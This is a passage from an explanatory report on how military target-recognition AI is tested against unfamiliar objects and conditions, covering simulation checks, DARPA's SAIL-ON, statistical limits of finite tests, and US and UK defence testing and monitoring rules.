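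A recognizer may do poorly on a simulated image because the simulation is flawed, or do well because the simulation left out what makes the real scene difficult. To check how realistic the simulation is, testers can compare the recognizer's answers on real and simulated images of the same vehicle from the same view. The SAMPLE radar collection, described earlier, contains such pairs.

To reveal a recognizer's weak spots, simulated images must cause errors on the same views as real images, not just give the same average accuracy. Suppose a recognizer is right on 80 of 100 real images and on 80 of their simulated counterparts. If it gets both images wrong in the same 20 pairs, testers can use the simulation to predict which views are difficult. If the errors are unrelated, it will get both images wrong in only about 4 pairs, and the simulation is useless for finding weak spots.

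Testers can also check whether simulated images are realistic by training a recognizer only on them. If they resemble real images, the recognizer should work on real ones too. When the TNO team trained a detector only on photographs edited with Flux, it did badly even on plain vehicles, which suggests that the editing had left its own traces in the images. These checks need real images of the condition being simulated, and none exist for a cover or vehicle that nobody has seen yet.

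### AdaptSAPS: a new mission with new conditions

In the tests described so far, the recognizer's training ends before the test begins. The US Air Force's AdaptSAPS problem set, posted in August 2003, let the recognizer learn during the test. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes its ten "missions", each with 120 radar images drawn from MSTAR. The recognizer examines one image at a time and estimates the probability that the image contains a target. The program then reveals the true answer, which the recognizer can use to improve.

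The researchers deliberately kept the initial training set small, with 72 images of a single T72 tank at one depression angle and 72 images of the easiest background. These four examples show different ways the later missions departed from that set.

| Mission | Targets | Background | Confusers | Share of targets, confusers and background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Benign | T72, as in training | Fields and forest canopy | None | 40%, 0%, 60% |
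| 5, Hard clutter | T72 in varied conditions | Isolated man-made objects, such as small buildings | Slicy, an artificial test object | 40%, 10%, 50% |
| 6, Confusers | T72 in varied conditions | Edges of roads and tree lines, car parks | Slicy, lorry, bulldozer | 40%, 30%, 30% |
| 10, Hard | Several combat vehicles | As in mission 5 | Slicy, lorry, bulldozer | 40%, 30%, 30% |

The score is (*E* + 1 − *D*)/2, and lower is better. *E* is the typical gap between the estimated probabilities and the actual share of targets, measured over five groups of images. *D* is the AUROC for separating targets from non-targets. A recognizer with *E* = 0.20 and *D* = 0.90 scores 0.15, and so does one with *E* = 0.05 and *D* = 0.75. The first gives misleading probabilities and the second separates targets poorly, so testers need to see *E* and *D* separately.

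AdaptSAPS reports the score for each quarter of a mission to show whether the recognizer is improving. A quarter has only 30 images, six in each of five groups, so one image changes a group's share of targets by 17 percentage points. Wise and colleagues warn that the error term depends on sample size, and say larger missions would also be of interest.

The feedback is unrealistically good. Wise and colleagues imagine human analysts supplying it in the field, but the program always gives the correct answer. It also signals the start of each new mission, so the test can't measure whether the recognizer would detect the change by itself. All the images were already public, so researchers could study the surprises in advance.

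### SAIL-ON: surprises chosen by somebody else

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) addressed these last two problems in a programme called SAIL-ON. In its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA complained that researchers often created both the novelty in their tests and the solutions to it. It therefore had one group of teams build software that generates novel situations and another group build AI systems to cope with them, while a government team checked the results independently. One key challenge DARPA listed was making the novelty hard for both the AI systems and their developers to predict.

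A typical test used the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* describes trials of 100 games, in which the evaluators changed something about the game partway through the trial and kept the change for the remaining games. According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), the evaluators kept the novelty generator secret, and each player program had to signal when it was confident that it had detected a change. To help the teams prepare for later rounds, the evaluators occasionally released a few novelties they had already used.

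The table shows how often one team's program detected the change, with the best competing program's rate in brackets. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) labels the kinds of change only as CN, AN and RN, which presumably stand for new classes, attributes and representations.

| Kind of change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CN (class) | 40% (20%) | 47% (20%) | 48% (24%) |
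| AN (attribute) | 90% (80%) | 90% (90%) | 75% (20%) |
| RN (representation) | 52% (3%) | 32% (13%) | 32% (20%) |

Detecting a change and coping with it were different skills. The team's program won 76% of its games before any change. With hard RN changes, it detected the change only 32% of the time but won 82% of its games. With hard CN changes, it detected the change 48% of the time and won 29% of its games. Some changes presumably made the game easier or left its strategy intact. Recording both detections and wins lets a tester see which changes the program missed and which ones mattered.

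*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) applied the programme's ideas to a simulated air strike. The program that planned the attack had learned to avoid missile launchers of a fixed range. When the researchers increased the range, the program didn't detect the change and kept sending aircraft, which the launchers shot down. The scoring gives 0 for failure, 0.5 for breaking off the mission and 1 for success. A recognizer scored this way would get partial credit for rejecting an object it could not identify.

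Chadwick and colleagues also sorted possible surprises into eight levels, from new objects to new rules and events, though they admit that the list doesn't cover every possible novelty. It helps testers notice categories they have neglected, such as a decoy or a sensor that sends false data. Both tests concerned programs that choose actions, so the detection rates above don't apply to image recognizers. An independent team could still test image recognizers the same way, by inserting an unlisted vehicle or a new paint scheme into a stream of images.

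*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) comes closer to that with a test built from automatic camera images of animals in the Serengeti. The test includes several kinds of novelty, and the software must detect that an image is novel, work out in what way, and choose a suitable response. Tematelewo argues that most systems handle only one kind of novelty, so one built to find unusual objects may struggle when the lighting, viewing angle and occlusion also change.

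Testing with a stream of inputs also shows how long detection takes. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) reports tests of software designed to recognize ships by the characteristics of their radio transmissions and raise an alarm when a ship is unknown. At one threshold, it caught 86.4% of unknown ships within 50 transmissions and raised false alarms in 5.1% of trials with known ships. These detections typically took about 16 transmissions, or between half a minute and three minutes. A lower threshold cut the delay to about 6 transmissions but raised false alarms to 13.8%. A much higher one cut false alarms to 1.0% but missed 37% of unknown ships.

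At a 5% false-alarm rate, a version that judged each transmission separately caught 66% of unknown ships, while the version that accumulated evidence across transmissions caught 85%. A recognizer following a vehicle through video could also accumulate evidence, but successive frames look nearly the same, so it might repeat the same mistake.

DARPA's programme began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020). DARPA now marks it as complete on its web page, *SAIL-ON*, and no longer maintains the description there.

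### Field trials

He et al. place field trials at the end of a recognizer's development, after laboratory tests and tests with simulated equipment. Only a field trial exposes the recognizer to the real sensor, weather and terrain together, including things the planners did not intend to test. However, each trial is limited to the conditions at its site. The radar images in the public MSTAR collection, for example, come from two campaigns, near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996.

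The STORE project used drones as well as stationary and moving ground vehicles, but Alblas and colleagues say that having only two locations limited the variety of surroundings in their study. They do not give the cost of the recordings, but the labour for ATRNet-STAR gives some idea of the scale. Collection and labelling took roughly 104 person-months, more than half of which went to labelling.

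Testers can save effort by working out which conditions take longest to change. A drone circling a parked vehicle records all 36 headings in one flight, but moving vehicles to another site and covering them takes much longer. Ten vehicles, four coverings and five backgrounds make 200 arrangements, but 50 are enough to include every pair of these conditions. If the drone circles each arrangement at all three depression angles, the trial covers every pair in the earlier example.

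Mock vehicles can stand in for equipment that an army can't obtain, but they have to resemble the original to the sensor under test. A full-size dummy might look right to a daylight camera but lack the heat of an engine or the radar reflections of a steel hull. If a recognizer rejects the dummy, it may be responding to those differences, in which case testers would learn little about how it handles the real vehicle.

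### Searching the errors for patterns

Testers can also work backwards from the recognizer's mistakes. In **error-slice discovery**, they look for groups of similar images on which the recognizer does unusually badly. An analyst can do this by sorting through wrong answers, but the work is slow. Alblas and colleagues tried to automate it in a September 2026 study at TNO.

The method first runs the recognizer on test images with known labels. A vision-language model then turns each image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Because the main object dominates this embedding, the software subtracts the average embedding of the object's class. In a simplified case with two numbers, one for "Leopard 2" and one for "snow", an image might have (5, 3) and the average Leopard 2 image (5, 1). Subtraction leaves (0, 2), which reflects only the unusual amount of snow. The software then groups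 images with similar remainders, and a second model, GPT-5 mini, describes in up to five words what ten images from each group have in common.

On the photographs of dogs, the method found a group of cluttered, blurry images on which the classifier was right 71% of the time, compared with 90% overall. That group had 14 images, so the difference is two or three extra mistakes. The method left 53% of the photographs ungrouped. It worked better on the artificially altered photographs, where it sorted all the images into three groups that largely matched the types of alteration, such as vertical bars.

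Military images proved harder. The researchers took 289 cropped pictures of vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine and used a version of CLIP as a zero-shot classifier to label each vehicle by function, such as armoured personnel carrier or truck. It was right on 81% of the images from the first video, 45% from the second and 88% from the third. The second video's low quality probably explains part of the drop, but the videos also differ in vehicles and scenes. The videos may have been in the model's original training data, so the two higher figures could be too high.

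The software mostly grouped the images by which of the three videos they came from. Its worst group contained 57 images, nearly all from the second video, and the classifier got 44% of them right. The automatic description was "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", which omits the obvious problem of poor image quality. When the researchers combined three military collections with 2,197 images, they got 22 groups. Most of the groups were drawn from a single collection, and the descriptions were similar.

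Alblas and colleagues conclude that such methods are "not yet suitable to fully automate" the checking of AI models but could help analysts decide where to look. Testers using the method don't have to name the troublesome condition in advance, but it can find only weaknesses that the test images reveal, and someone has to label those images first.

### The tools in use

Several of these methods exist as software that other testers can use. The research organisation CUBRC developed SOLVE, a framework that runs military simulators to generate data and test mission-planning software. Researchers in SAIL-ON used SOLVE to generate series of simulated battles in which a novelty appears after a chosen number of battles. AdaptSAPS was a free package of more than a dozen MATLAB programs, and 41 people or organisations had downloaded it from the Air Force's data site by January 2004.

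The Pentagon's main current effort is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), run by its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes military programmes building their own test tools, with few guarantees that the tools would work together. JATIC develops shared tools. Its products cover robustness, explainability and the ability to repeat an experiment, according to CDAO's *Analytic Tools*.

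JATIC tests only the AI model, and it initially focused on image classification and object detection, according to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). The slides list a lack of tools for testing under operationally realistic conditions among the key problems. Testing a model by itself also can't show whether an operator would notice a rejected object on the screen.

JATIC was still on CDAO's website in July 2026, and the office's *Pathway to AI Readiness* listed it beside the Pentagon's guides to testing AI. CDAO used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense but now belongs to the chief technology officer's organisation, a change that some analysts feared would sideline its work. Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had let the office work faster. He was speaking of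 the office as a whole, so his remark doesn't show how the move has affected JATIC.

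## How much can a finite test prove about unknown classes?

Suppose testers show a recognizer 300 images of ten vehicle types that its developers left out of training, and it rejects every image. Treating the images as 300 separate trials puts the failure rate below about 1%. But the test covered only ten vehicle types, and rejecting all ten is compatible with a recognizer that fails on 26% of unknown types. The 26% figure also assumes that the ten types are a random sample of those the recognizer will encounter in use, which military testers can rarely arrange.

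### What a clean result shows

If a recognizer fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 2%, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is 0.2%. With *p* = 0.5%, it is 22%. Observing no failures in 300 trials is therefore strong evidence against a 2% failure rate but weak evidence against a 0.5% rate.

Statisticians usually rule out every rate at which a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

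*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a recognizer has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.99%. A common shortcut is 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this "rule of three" for samples above 30. For ten trials without a failure, the shortcut gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%. Any failure raises the bound, and one failure in ten trials raises it to 39%.

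The formula treats failures as random, but a recognizer usually gives the same answer each time it receives the same image. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the randomness comes from the surroundings, which supply the inputs. A failure rate therefore depends on both the software and its inputs. If a recognizer's only error is to mistake one unlisted howitzer for a tank, its failure rate is zero wherever that howitzer is absent.

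Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered systems such as aircraft controls, where engineers want a failure probability of about one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. Testing one unit until it could be expected to fail once would take more than a million years. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise concludes that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is a little more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he shows that testers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that they can in every case.

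### Why the vehicle type is the unit

Trials are independent only if the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions aren't independent because they are nearly identical. A recognizer that accepts an unlisted howitzer seen from 40° will probably accept it from 45° too. Further images of that howitzer show more precisely how the recognizer handles it, but they provide almost no evidence about how it would handle an unlisted rocket launcher.

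Testers who want to know about unknown types in general therefore have to count types and define failure on a type in advance, for example as accepting more than 10% of its images. If every type in the test passes, the table gives the upper bound on the share of unknown types that would fail.

| Withheld types, all passed | 95% upper bound on the share of types that fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
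| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Published radar tests are in the top rows of this table. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) used seven MSTAR types as known classes and three as unknown. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) used six known and four unknown. Such tests can compare methods on the same few types, but even a perfect score would not give a useful upper limit on how often a method fails on other types.

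Larger collections help less than their size suggests. ATRNet-STAR, with 40 types, is the largest public set of radar vehicle images that Shaya knows of. If developers trained a recognizer on ten of those types and it rejected the other 30, the bound would be 9.5%. But the types are not fully independent. *ATRNet-STAR* groups them into 21 subclasses by size and special structure, and a recognizer fooled by one van may well be fooled by a similar one. If the subclasses are the independent units, rejecting all 21 would give a bound of 13%, and no vehicles would be left for training.

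Testers could get more tests from a small collection by withholding each type from training in turn. But each run trains a different network, so the results apply to the training method, not to the recognizer an army would field, which would be trained on all the types. The two trucks in the earlier radar test show that adding a type to the class list can change which other types a network rejects.

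When a recognizer fails on an unknown type, its developers will want to train on that type, which then can't be used again to test unknown types. The retrained recognizer must also be tested again. Butler and Finelli examined statistical models that carry evidence from one version of a program to the next, and found that these models still required impractical amounts of testing to establish very low failure rates.

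### The random-draw assumption

The bounds in the table assume that the tested types are drawn at random from the unknown types the recognizer will meet, with common types more likely to be drawn than rare ones. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) notes that the measured error no longer predicts performance if the test inputs and field inputs come from different distributions.

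In some fields the assumption is reasonable. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of scientists who monitor streams by identifying the insects in water samples. Some belong to species the software was never trained on, but the next sample will probably contain much the same unfamiliar species as the last.

Under that condition, Liu and colleagues could guarantee a chosen detection rate without any labelled examples of unfamiliar species. Their method needs one set of images of known species only and one unlabelled mixed set in which the share of unfamiliar insects, α, is known. Software scores each image by how unusual it looks. Suppose α is 10%, and 95% of the known insects but only 86% of the mixed set score below some threshold. Known insects make up 90% of the mixed set, so those below the threshold account for 0.9 × 95%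 = 85.5% of it. The remaining 0.5% must be unfamiliar insects. That is 5% of all the unfamiliar insects, so the other 95% score above the threshold and are detected.

The method's guarantee holds only if later unfamiliar insects come from the same population as those in the mixed set. Liu and colleagues say this kind of guarantee is "not appropriate for adversarial settings".

Tests of target recognizers don't meet the assumption that unknown classes are a random sample, partly because testers use the targets they can get. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), two of whom work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, write in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* that the cost of radar collection limits the number of different targets, and that nobody knows which targets might be present in a live environment. The ATRNet-STAR team set out to collect as many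 types as possible, which gives variety but not a random sample of any country's traffic. In the test with three unknown MSTAR types, the researchers took the split between known and unknown types from earlier work. Choosing classes for convenience could make a test too easy or too hard, and the results don't show which.

### When an opponent chooses

The assumption also fails because an opponent can respond to the recognizer, as the Russian crews who striped their trucks may have been trying to do. The share of unknown objects that the recognizer gets wrong is what matters when they turn up at random, but when an opponent chooses them, it matters more whether any type or covering makes the recognizer fail and whether the opponent can find it.

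The same formula describes the opponent's search. If a recognizer fails on 5% of possible unknown types, an opponent who tries 40 types chosen independently at random has an 87% chance that at least one works. A test on 59 types without a failure is enough to put the bound at 5%, but it would offer little reassurance against an opponent who could try as many alternatives. The calculation is pessimistic in one way, because it ignores the resources each attempt takes and the difficulty of learning which attempts succeeded.

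Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method of rejecting single inputs beats chance against every possible kind of unknown. The proof applies even to software that knows the distribution of known images exactly, so more training data would not remove the limit. A rejection method reduces each image to one score. Suppose the score depends only on a vehicle's outline. Unknown vehicles with familiar outlines then get the same scores as known ones, and a threshold that accepts 95% of known vehicles accepts 95% of these too. A different score would fail on different unknowns. Zhang and colleagues conclude that anyone evaluating such a method must first specify which unknowns matter.

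Each reply below relies on an assumption other than a random draw, and a tester has to judge which assumption is easiest to defend for a given weapon and place.

### Restricting where the system is used

An army can use a recognizer only in areas and at times where unknown objects are rare. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, write the total error rate as

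(1 − α) × error on known objects + α × error on unknown objects,

where α is now the share of unknown objects among everything the system meets. Suppose a recognizer wrongly rejects 2% of known objects and wrongly accepts 26% of unknown ones. Where a fifth of all objects are unknown, the total is 6.8%. Where one in a hundred is unknown, it is 2.2%, and nearly all of that comes from known objects. The recognizer is no better at handling novelty, but it meets less of it. (In the earlier example of a system examining 1,000 objects, 950 were something other than known targets, which is the opposite situation.)

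In a small area, it may also be possible to list the unknown types instead of sampling them. *Missing data as data* notes that a count of zero is stronger evidence when nearly the whole population has been checked. If a survey finds that a closed area contains 12 unlisted vehicle types and the recognizer rejects all 12, no untested types remain for the bound to cover, though new views of those vehicles could still cause errors.

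This reply assumes that someone can keep α below a set limit. The US Navy's closure of its missile range did not keep the freighter *Jagvivek* out. An opponent can also deliberately bring new objects into the area.

The remaining errors are also harder to measure when unfamiliar items are rare. Liu and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, aiming to catch 98% of unfamiliar items. When 1% of the items were unfamiliar, it caught 71% on average with 100 items in each set and 93% with 10,000. A formal guarantee requires far more data. By their formula, being 95% sure of catching at least 90% of unfamiliar items, with the threshold set to aim for 95%, takes about 315,000 items in each set when 10% are unfamiliar and about 35 million when 1% are. Liu and colleagues found the formula overcautious, but rarer unfamiliar items do require larger sets, because a collection with few of them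 contains little information about them.

They also say that users may be able to accept a lower detection rate where unfamiliar items are rare, but not where missing even one poses a serious threat. A civilian bus that strays into a closed area could be such a case.

### Arguing from how the system works

Some claims about untested objects follow from a system's design. Suppose the software measures an object's length in a radar image and rejects anything longer than 12 metres. If the measurement works, the software will reject every 16-metre lorry, including makes that no tester has seen. Testers can check the measurement on a few vehicles, without sampling different types of lorry. The length rule would not reject a 7-metre lorry, however, so the system could still mistake one for a target.

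For learned scores, the assumptions are harder to check. Garov and Chaudhuri show that software can learn to reject unknown objects if their images always differ from those of known objects by more than some fixed distance. In effect, the software accepts an image only if it lies within that distance of a training image, so it never accepts an unknown object, and with enough training images it rejects few known ones. This gap is required even if the two groups never produce identical images, and an unlisted tank that closely resembles a listed one may produce images closer than the fixed distance. Images of known vehicles alone can't show whether that will happen.

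Another argument from design relies on combining recognizers. If one recognizer uses visible images and another thermal ones, each fails on 10% of unknown types, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only 1%. If the same look-alikes fool both, the figure stays at 10%. Butler and Finelli found the same weakness in running several separately written versions of a program. Experiments could not justify assuming that the versions fail independently at the very low failure rates engineers wanted. Confirming the 1% directly would take 299 withheld types with no joint failure, and the argument was meant to avoid a test that large.

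### Testing the worst plausible cases

Testers can also pick the objects most likely to fool the recognizer instead of drawing a random sample. Flynn and colleagues divide targets into "mission targets," the types the recognizer should name; "in-library confusers," other vehicles that it learns to reject during training; and "out-of-library confusers," which appear only in the test. Testers could fill the last group with the closest look-alikes they can find. A failure would show a definite weakness, while a pass would be evidence that the recognizer can handle easier objects too, but only if the testers have ranked the difficulty correctly.

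That ranking depends on the recognizer. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) showed this with two artificial datasets in *No True State-of-the-Art?*. In the first, the unknown points lay far from all the known points and from the boundary between the known classes. A distance-based method separated them perfectly (an AUROC of 100%), while the softmax score rated every unknown point as more familiar than every known one (0%). In the second, the unknown points lay near the boundary, close to a few stray known points. The softmax score reached 100% and the distance-based method 32.5%.

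The pattern held for real photographs. None of three popular methods did best on all 16 pairs of known and unknown collections, and the ranking also depended on the amount of training data. The Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN, the softmax variant, on 12 of the 16 pairs with the full training sets but on only 3 with a tenth of the images. A list of worst cases made for one recognizer may therefore be too easy for its successor, even if the successor uses the same method with more data. Testers would have to remake the list for each version, and could still leave out the object that an opponent finds.

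### Reporting results by condition

A single number averages over conditions that a user may never meet in the same mix. Testers can instead report results separately for each condition, so users can find the one that applies. Shaya's results by angle gap are a good example, because a user can look up the gap for each image.

This reply depends on results being similar within each condition, and Shaya's are only roughly similar. His networks averaged 57% when the training and test angles were 15° apart, but individual combinations of angles ranged from 37% to 73%. Images taken at 60° were especially hard, and no network trained without that angle exceeded 42% on them. A user who predicted a network's score from the size of the gap alone could be off by 20 points.

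Dividing the results by condition also leaves less evidence for each one. If testers spread 60 withheld types over five kinds of scene, each scene gets 12, and even with no failures in a scene, the upper bound on its failure rate is 22%. Showing all 60 types in every scene would keep each bound near 5% if there were no failures, but testers would have to photograph 300 combinations of vehicle and scene. Users must also be able to recognize the conditions at the time. A radar operator can read the angle and see snow in the forecast, but may have no way of knowing that a vehicle of an unlisted type has entered the area.

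## What do defence test rules require, before and after fielding?

US rules require testers to use inputs unlike the training data, to monitor systems in service and to retest them after changes. The rules don't set the share of unknown objects that a recognizer must reject or list the novel conditions that every test must cover. Programme offices and testers must decide both, while Pentagon leaders press for faster fielding.

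### The directive on autonomous weapons

The main American text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank does not, so a drone sent to attack any T-72 it finds is autonomous.

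Homing missiles that find their target after launch count as semi-autonomous if launch procedures maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. This condition, which was not met when the Harpoon hit the *Jagvivek*, concerns the target's surroundings more than the seeker.

Both kinds of weapon must pass realistic tests, however the U.S. Department of Defense buys them. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". These countermeasures presumably include netting and striped paint. The department also lists decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, so a seeker that mistakes an unlisted lorry for a tank has failed even if nothing in it broke.

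The directive calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but doesn't specify those levels. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, as well as "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements of a weapon. Testers must check that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the standard is only as demanding as those requirements.

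During an attack, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits must stop or request operator input. A clock and a position fix can trigger this rule by showing that the weapon has exceeded its time or area limits. An unlisted vehicle that receives a high score as a tank would not trigger it, because the weapon has no indication that it is outside its limits.

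Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised systems that target objects rather than people and defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify for the second exemption. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in urgent cases, but the waiver doesn't cover the testing requirements.

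The force of the directive's wording is disputed. The 2012 version used "shall", which Human Rights Watch (2023) reads as a legal obligation, and the 2023 version uses "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was unintentional and followed the department's style guide. Either way, the directive is internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

### The manual and the guidebooks

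The directive gives little detail on test data. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives more. It covers operational testing, in which testers check whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. The manual focuses on supervised learning, the method behind most target recognizers, and excludes generative AI and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature.

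A slide from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, separates instructions and manuals, which set out what the department requires, from guidebooks, which explain how to do it. The developmental-testing guidebook quoted in earlier sections is therefore advice. So is a companion volume on autonomous systems that the U.S. Department of Defense (2025) completed in September 2025. The manual itself also mixes firm duties with options:

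| Subject | What the manual provides | Operative word |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test set | Data that developers never see, including out-of-distribution samples | "will" |
| Growth of that set over time | Wider coverage of realistic conditions | "may" |
| Adequacy of the test | Testers define criteria, such as how far test data differ from training data | "must" |
| Users | Testers evaluate whether users recognize and react to unexpected behaviour | "will" |
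| After fielding | The programme manager sets criteria that trigger new operational tests | "must" |
| Data drift | Test organizations enable timely detection | "must" |
| Rejection of unknown objects | No rate | None |

The manual addresses novel inputs most directly through its independent test set, but testers could comply without testing unknown classes. "Out-of-distribution samples" could mean a familiar tank in new weather. The set must have no item in common with the training data, but two photographs of the same tank taken a second apart are different items. The manual also tells testers to draw on existing scenarios, such as those used in defence planning, so the set is less likely to contain something the planners had not considered.

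The required performance measures have a similar gap. A test strategy must include measures "such as accuracy, precision, and recall", and must explain how testers will derive other measures to suit the mission. A programme could report all three from tests on listed vehicles only. Precision would look high because the test would contain no lorries or buses that the recognizer could mislabel as tanks.

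The manual does not require each programme to state a rejection rate and name the unknown objects it is based on, though it could. There are reasons not to set a single rate for all programmes, since a rate depends on which unknown objects testers choose, and a seeker over open sea needs a different standard from one over a town. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the office that oversees developmental testing, also describes the necessary methods and tools as still emerging.

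Britain's main text is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Its first part, a directive, requires the ministry to keep its AI within national and international law and in line with five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. A principle such as reliability doesn't specify how many unlisted vehicles a recognizer may report as targets, so somebody has to turn it into a figure for each system.

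### Fewer testers and faster fielding

The manual came from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees operational testing across the Pentagon. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He described some of its work as redundant and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that such a small staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes.

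The cut matters for novel inputs because the rules give this office much of the work after fielding. Under the directive, it sets standards for collecting data from systems in service and decides when a new operating state needs more testing. It also approves departures from the manual for the programmes it oversees. These duties can remain in the rules even if fewer people check that they are carried out.

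In January 2026 Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes the stated reason, "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". No replacement for the 2023 text seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

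A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision, asking what would protect troops and allies if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment over the use of force. According to DefenseScoop, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. Annual reviews could also be used to add a requirement on unknown objects.

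On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of October 2027 for initial operations. The team preparing the command will prototype a purchasing process that emphasizes "rapid testing and fielding", according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own operational test authority. Such a command would want drones quickly while also judging whether they work, but it could shorten the time between a unit meeting an unfamiliar vehicle and a developer hearing about it.

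To speed approval, a separate Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone systems requires approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk and reuse relevant test data, according to an announcement reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". For a learned recognizer, it is hard to know in advance whether a change is material. Moving from desert to forest may halve its accuracy even if the hardware and software stay the same.

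### Watching a fielded recognizer

The directive requires monitoring to identify when changes to a system or its surroundings call for more testing. Weapons that go through senior review must have a monitoring regime in place before fielding. The manual also requires test organizations to document unexpected outcomes and support measures such as automatic alerts and a return to an earlier software version.

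Data drift is a change over time in the inputs a system receives. Software can check for it without knowing the right answers, by comparing new images or scores with those from the acceptance test. Suppose a recognizer rejected 4% of objects in that test and now sees 500 unrelated objects a week. About 20 rejections would be normal, and chance would rarely produce more than 30. A week with 60 would be strong evidence that something had changed, but it wouldn't identify the cause.

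A confident error gives no such signal. If 40 of the 500 objects are unlisted howitzers and the recognizer labels them all as tanks, the number of rejections hardly changes, and a log of rejected objects would include none of the howitzers. The number of tank reports rises, and a commander might conclude that more tanks have arrived.

Units therefore also need to check a random sample of the objects the recognizer accepted. If 5% of its reports are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one error, and if 1% are wrong, the chance is 63%. Analysts must be able to establish what each object was, which may take a better image or a visit to the site. An attack drone destroys its own records on impact unless it has already transmitted them.

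### Retesting after an update

Under the directive, tests must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new input data. Later changes must be tested to ensure they have not degraded "critical safety features". The manual also requires test plans to identify the regression testing needed for each round of training. Regression testing repeats earlier tests to check whether something that used to work has stopped working.

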